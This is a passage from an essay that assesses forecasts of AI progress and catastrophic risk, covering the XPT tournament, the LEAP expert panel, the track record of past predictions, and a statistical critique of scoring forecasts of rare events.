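A simplified version shows why this could reward honest work. Ana has to predict the median forecast, *m*, of a group she cannot talk to. If she predicts *r*, her penalty is (*r* − *m*)², so her best prediction is her expected value of *m*. She believes the group's members are skilled and trying to find the true probability, so she thinks they will probably find any good evidence that she finds. If her research leads her to an estimate of 2%, then 2% is also her best guess of their median, so doing the research helps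 her predict it.

The reasoning is exact if *m* is the group's honest probability and the group starts from the same assumptions as Ana and knows at least everything she knows. She can't predict which way the group's extra knowledge would move her, because if she could, she would already have changed her probability. So her expected value for *m* is her own probability.

If the group doesn't know what Ana knows, the method rewards conventional opinion. Suppose she finds a strong argument that raises her own estimate from 2% to 10%, but she expects hardly anyone else to come across it. Her best prediction of the group's median is still about 2%. The XPT avoided part of this problem by collecting people's own forecasts separately, so Ana could report 10% as her belief and 2% as her prediction, but her reward would still depend only on the prediction.

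Forecasters could also coordinate without doing any research. If they all expect one another to give the same number, such as Toby Ord's published 10%, each gets a perfect score by giving it, whether or not anyone believes it. Organisers can guard against this by keeping the groups apart, but they must also assume that forecasters with no obvious number to settle on will expect one another to aim for the truth. That assumption is shaky for AI and extinction, because many estimates were already in print and XPT participants talked to one another for months.

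Even so, participants do not seem to have coordinated on published figures. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% was far below Ord's 10% and below most of the other well-known estimates that Hadshar lists, including 1.9% from the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants may still have drawn on what they knew of one another's opinions. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, which may explain that advantage.

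People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting other people's forecasts are also better at predicting the world, the true risk is probably lower than the medians for the full groups. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts but says it is unclear whether it holds over decades.

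This result is weak evidence, partly because the best-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. People also often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone who believed the risk was 30% and assumed others agreed would have scored badly, even if 30% was correct.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT gives a detailed picture of opinion in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to continue through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. The panel's 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400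 members of the US public.

Most LEAP questions are about things people can check within a few years, such as how much electricity AI will use or how many working hours it will assist. This has won over at least one critic of catastrophe estimates, Arvind Narayanan. He thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, but he advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

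Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement. The total variance of a set of forecasts has two parts:

total variance = average uncertainty within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Roughly half of the total spread came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they settled every disagreement. For example, when asked what share of new drug sales in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the top quarter of experts expected about 50% and the bottom quarter 10%, and each expert was also unsure of their own estimate.

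An expert's profession explained little of the disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between professional groups and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. People from industry were not notably more optimistic about progress than the other experts, but only 20 of them worked for the five leading companies the institute names, too few to show much about opinion inside those companies. The great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

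### How large an impact, and how good

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists to place AI's impact in 2040 on a "Technological Richter Scale" devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), and agriculture at level 9. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

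The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The superforecasters' answers were almost identical. Among panelists who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the experts' average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's had barely moved. A change in who replied therefore cannot explain the rise, as it might in the AI Impacts surveys. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer, 15% going up by more than that and 11% going down by more than that.

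Silver's scale measures the size of an impact and leaves open whether it is good. A cure for every disease and the collapse of civilisation could both reach level 10. The institute therefore also asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years:

| Answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
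| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so they cannot be compared directly with an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The share expecting a positive impact would still be 57.5% if all the optimistic experts were only slightly optimistic. An expert could also choose "somewhat positive" while fearing a small chance of disaster, as many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did.

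### The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity

In Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, nearly the same threshold as in the XPT. The experts' medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the superforecasters' from the Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg report. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds experts' forecasts assuming slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

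| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

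The two groups are much closer together than they were in the XPT. The experts' median for 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, while the superforecasters' went from 2.13% to 2.4%. The drop in the experts' median doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the XPT figure came from about 30 AI experts in a tournament that drew heavily on effective altruists, and LEAP has a larger and more varied panel. The superforecasters' past accuracy gives their lower estimate some weight, though they have underestimated recent AI progress by more than experts have, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

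The order reverses for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore seem more doubtful that the harm will reach a tenth of humanity than that AI will do serious harm. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could happen.

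LEAP also covers bad outcomes other than mass death. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

In September 2026 the institute began collecting forecasts from AI models too. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median answer of four leading language models. At launch, the median probability of an AI catastrophe of this size was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's main argument for trusting the models is that one matched superforecasters in July 2026 on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. But the models' training text presumably includes many human estimates of AI risk, so their answers are not independent evidence. Harford sees more promise in the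 project's forecasts of much smaller losses of life or money, which people can check and which may help them judge the larger risks.

### When the panel's own opinion decides the answer

The institute uses the panel's later opinion to settle some questions because no official statistic can. The first LEAP results show how easily people can misread the answers. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

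The institute had actually asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, in December 2030, that the world most closely matched each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of a scenario. In the same way, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

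Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid", so she sees no chance of a majority picking it. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will pick "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, so he puts the chance of a majority at 23%. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to almost 46%. The highest figure applies to an expert who expects either a bare majority or no votes at all.

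The words "most closely" also allowed panelists to vote for "rapid" in a world with no prize-worthy AI novels, as long as it resembled the rapid scenario more than the moderate one. The institute corrected its report after criticism from readers, including the blogger titotal, who published a full analysis of the error. The institute now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

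Wave 8's question about artificial general intelligence also depends on the panel's opinion, but experts answered it with a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. The system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

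Experts give this kind of AI even odds by 2050 only if an assumption holds, and people who quote the date overlook this. The assumption has an 80% chance of holding, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, about 40%. By 2065 it is about 60%, so the overall even-odds date falls between the two. Even that date is a forecast of when a panel will vote that the technology exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2040 but thinks the panel will take ten years to acknowledge it should answer 2050. LEAP is due to run only through 2028, so they would also have to guess who will be voting.

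## How the forecasts that have come due turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Participants in the XPT and LEAP also made near-term forecasts, some of which can now be scored.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Some founders of AI research expected it to succeed within a few decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 people would have built a machine that could design better machines and take on the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

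Working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts and found that people often exaggerate this early optimism. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

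A 1972 survey better reflects what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022. Unless the systems of 2022 count as human-level, about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic, but the 42% who chose the latest period have not been proved wrong. Other people underestimated progress, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who used to think that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Recent language models made him abandon that view.

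The best-known study of older forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common prediction, that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's.

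That conclusion was the result of a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the person had relied on expert intuition. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. His new figures appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

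| Who made the prediction | Share saying 10–25 years away | Share saying more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups appear to differ, although each contains few predictions. People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists had chosen to work on it. It wasn't possible to tell which group was most accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

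The preference for dates about twenty years away remained after the correction. Armstrong and Sotala also found it among 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer predictions shared the same biases. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012. In their data, only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the popular joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

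### The first XPT results

Early predictions were mostly single dates chosen by the people who made them. In the XPT, 169 people gave forecasts on the same questions in 2022, so the organisers can compare their accuracy. By mid-2025 the organisers had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. (The count of 172 is larger than the 59 mentioned earlier, presumably because it treats different deadlines as separate questions.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI actually achieved:

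| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than expected in all four cases, and the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it is safer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If they had been independent, the probability of seeing all four would have been about 65 times higher on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'.

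Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so caution about technology in general cannot explain the error. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

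Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, rather than a better understanding of AI. Either explanation fits the AI results, and there are too few AI questions to tell which is right.

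Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Participants therefore had some skill that the public lacked.

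Individual participants still failed to beat the very simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, so its strong overall performance depends on the mix of questions.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than an individual forecaster's by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but the evidence for this is weak, and it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

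### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would help them decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the best forecasters had also given unusually low probabilities of catastrophe, that would have been some reason to favour the low numbers. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

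Superforecasters did not prove more accurate in this tournament, so their record in it can't justify preferring their estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI to the AI experts' 3%. The experts made smaller errors on AI benchmarks, which someone could cite in favour of their estimate, but the participants who forecast best overall were no more inclined towards high estimates than the others.

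The result also makes the reciprocal scores less informative. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts had tended to give lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, but those who were good at predicting events had not.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that accuracy and long-range judgement are unrelated. Luck affects anyone's score on a few dozen questions, and it makes a real relationship look weaker:

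observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from skill)

If half of the variation came from skill and the true correlation was 0.2, the expected result would be about 0.14. For 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction, and larger for questions that fewer people answered. The test could therefore have missed a modest relationship, although it probably would have detected a strong one. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the test is even weaker evidence about whether people who are good at forecasting AI in particular have distinctive views on its dangers.

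More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, superforecasters will have greatly underestimated AI progress again, as they did on the benchmarks. Otherwise, the result will hardly show which group forecast better, because both thought it unlikely.

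### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

By the time LEAP began in 2025, its panelists had seen ChatGPT and several years of rapid progress, yet some of their forecasts were still much too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

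The size of this jump is uncertain because there were only 15 problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model that could solve 20% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. So the forecast was too low, but the 33% score may overstate by how much.

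LEAP panelists also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete reliably, as measured by the research group METR. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model managed 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months left.

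The final result is not due until the end of December, but the experts and superforecasters will have guessed too high only if progress halts abruptly. In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. Reaching eight hours from the May result would take fewer than two doublings, and the measure had just doubled in a single update. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, the reverse of the pattern on the XPT's benchmarks.

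People who already expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts and the results:

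| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the XPT, a person's accuracy on near-term questions was little help in judging whether to trust their longer-range view. One reason may be that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how relevant those scores are to replacing human workers.

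Forecasts that AI would transform the world within a few years have erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI increasingly automates its own development. Co-author Eli Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also says they never expected to get every event right, because such a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true exactly.

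In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of their scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of events in the scenario would take about three years. They also acknowledged that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers' work in early 2025. A METR study published after the scenario found that AI tools were slowing some developers down.

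The authors graded their own work, but they are unlikely to have been lenient in their own favour, because their overall grade counts against their original timeline. The 65% average combines very different results. For example, a commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, writing as one of the graders, says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

Some individual forecasts were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public claims about that year, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which its author judges mostly false. Another person gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. None of the models did, although a single failure doesn't prove that the 60% estimate was wrong.

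In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models were writing passable school essays soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more than three years ahead of that date. Well-calibrated forecasters should see about half of such milestones arrive early, so one early arrival doesn't by itself show that they were wrong. Forecasts like this are also harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores, because nobody is responsible for deciding when AI's essays are good enough.

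### Capabilities and consequences

Most of the resolved AI questions concern what AI can do. An estimate of catastrophic risk also depends on how people use AI, what harm it causes and how governments and companies respond. The AI Digest survey included a few questions on wider effects, and its participants found these harder than the benchmark questions.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion. Many participants had expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. A forecaster who graded her own predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence was also much too pessimistic about revenue, though somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

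Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on these questions partly because they did not have as much good data to extrapolate from. A benchmark can have a series of past scores, while a new kind of social effect may have no earlier record. An investor who perfectly predicted AI's commercial success might also still have no idea how dangerous the technology would become.

The survey's questions on danger used OpenAI's risk categories. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions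 are too few to show whether the participants had forecasting skill.

These ratings also describe what a company believes its models could help someone do, not actual harm, and the company can change the categories. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast that the company would raise its persuasion rating.

Participants also overestimated how much AI would worry the public. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Public concern matters for longer-range forecasts because some LEAP forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one happens. The survey result is only weak evidence against that expectation, since AI had not yet caused a disaster large enough to test it.

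## Whether skill at predicting an unprecedented event can be measured

The forecasts that have come due mostly concern what AI can do or how quickly people adopt it, and none concerns anything like extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: count similar past cases, deduce the number from a trusted theory, or point to a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction from AI. Their arguments about past cases and theory are good. Their best-known calculation, about track records, is too pessimistic by a factor of at least a thousand, but correcting it still does not justify trusting the forecasts.

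### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different reference class, or set of past accidents, might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever plainly correct, and that AI differs from car accidents only in degree. But they consider AI far harder to classify than even the hardest political question, because none of the proposed classes involves building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one.

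One proposed reference class is the extinction of animal species. Humans have wiped out some less capable species, and people worry that advanced AI could do the same to humans. But the frequency of extinction depends heavily on which species and centuries one counts. The comparison is also imperfect because people design AI systems, while no extinct animal designed the species that wiped it out.

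Another comparison is with the great economic transformations, such as the industrial revolution and, if we count it, the spread of farming. Humanity survived both, but two cases are very little evidence. If each had carried a 77% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a one in twenty chance of surviving both.

Thousands of accidents and attacks are on record, but all were far smaller than the event being forecast, so a forecaster has to extrapolate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal does this for terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of attacks falls as the number of deaths rises, following a curve called a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure that titotal advises readers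 not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent, which sets the curve's steepness, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. The data for AI are worse, because there are far fewer deaths to count and they involve today's systems, not the ones people fear.

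Molly Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that many of the gravest risks, including nuclear escalation, lack a clear reference class, and that people have to judge them anyway. Anyone who calls the risk from AI negligible is also relying on some model of how such events unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much, and a reader commenting on their essay doubts that they can be confident in that prediction if forecasts are so unreliable.

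Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were useful even though the question had no obvious reference class. But this is one success, chosen by a Metaculus employee, and the question resolved within months while news arrived daily.

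Several poor reference classes can together narrow down an answer if they err in different directions, but these narrow it very little. The economic transformations are compatible with anything up to about 77%, and extrapolations like titotal's can produce probabilities in the billionths. The XPT medians, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, both fall within that range, so the classes give no reason to prefer either.

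### Theory

Scientists can extrapolate from the frequency of small asteroid impacts to that of larger ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these estimates give the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened in human history.

The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. As titotal notes, the method gives the chance that a large asteroid will arrive, but not the chance that people will deflect it. For AI, nearly all the uncertainty is about what people will invent and how they will manage it. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct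 estimate would not show whether people could control the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also read XPT participants' reasons for their forecasts and found speculation rather than quantitative models.

A forecaster without a complete theory can break the problem into steps and estimate each one. This often helps, but titotal warns that it can go badly wrong. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The stages were probably not independent, because whatever helped a candidate survive the early ones would also help him in the later ones. Errors in the individual steps also multiply. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically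 be wrong by a factor of five or six.

Without cases or a theory, little prevents a very large error. Someone with no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows the answer is between about ten thousand and a billion, but a small probability has no comparable lower bound. Titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, trying to be modest, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's guess is about 700 times too high.

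Uncertainty can raise a forecaster's stated probability even when she makes no mistake. Suppose she finds 1%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally believable. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.34%, although the middle value is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the middle value is closer to what most people understand by her "true belief".

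### A track record for rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster when nobody can justify a probability directly. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F's better score to show.

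They answer that it would take about 100 million under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, and conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. These figures assume, as they mention only briefly, that F and G forecast different events. Most of the variation in F's and G's scores therefore comes from which events each happened to get.

When both answer the same questions, that luck cancels. On every question with a true probability of 1% or more, F and G give the same answer and get the same score. They differ only on the remaining 1% of questions. For such a question with true probability *p*, let Δ₀ be F's lead over G if the event does not happen and Δ₁ the lead if it does. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the general formulas:

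mean lead = Δ₀ + *p*(Δ₁ − Δ₀)

variance of the lead = *p*(1 − *p*)(Δ₁ − Δ₀)²

Suppose *p* is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about 0.009 on G if nothing happens and loses 2.3 if the event occurs. F's lead therefore grows slowly and steadily, with rare large setbacks, and the question is how long it takes to stand out from them.

The rest of this calculation is new and does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor or from Serafini and colleagues. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and average over all the questions, including those on which the two forecasters tie. Leaving out negligible terms, the results are:

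| Score | F's mean lead per question | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ε²/4 | ε²/4 |
| Brier | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 |

For the lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level (one-sided), its expected size should be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² × variance ÷ (mean lead)², which is 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, no question produces a tie and the number needed falls by another factor of 100.

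| Questions needed | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probability under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because about five of the thousand events would happen and the usual bell-curve approximation is poor with so few. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are also rough, because they kept the powers of ε and dropped the constants. Including the constants would raise their answers to about 2 billion and 2 trillion. The reason for the improvement matters more than the exact numbers. A fair test of skill at rare events needs a thousand or so rare events that both people have forecast, which is demanding but possible in some fields.

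Earthquake forecasters come close to measuring this kind of skill. They divide a region into a grid of small cells, and each model gives a probability that an earthquake will strike each cell within a set period. Almost every cell has no earthquake in that period, but there are many cells. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores and not ranking the models if the interval includes zero.

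A simpler test applies to a single forecaster. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each time, there is only about a 5% chance that it won't happen in 299 independent cases. Roughly 300 cases without the event would therefore count against an estimate of 1%. The same test would need 99 cases for the XPT experts' estimate of 3% and 787 for the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from AI, though, a case would be a civilisation that has built advanced AI, and nobody has observed even one. The scoring rules could measure skill if comparable cases existed, but the lack of them is a problem for track records just as it is for reference classes.

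### What scores on ordinary questions show

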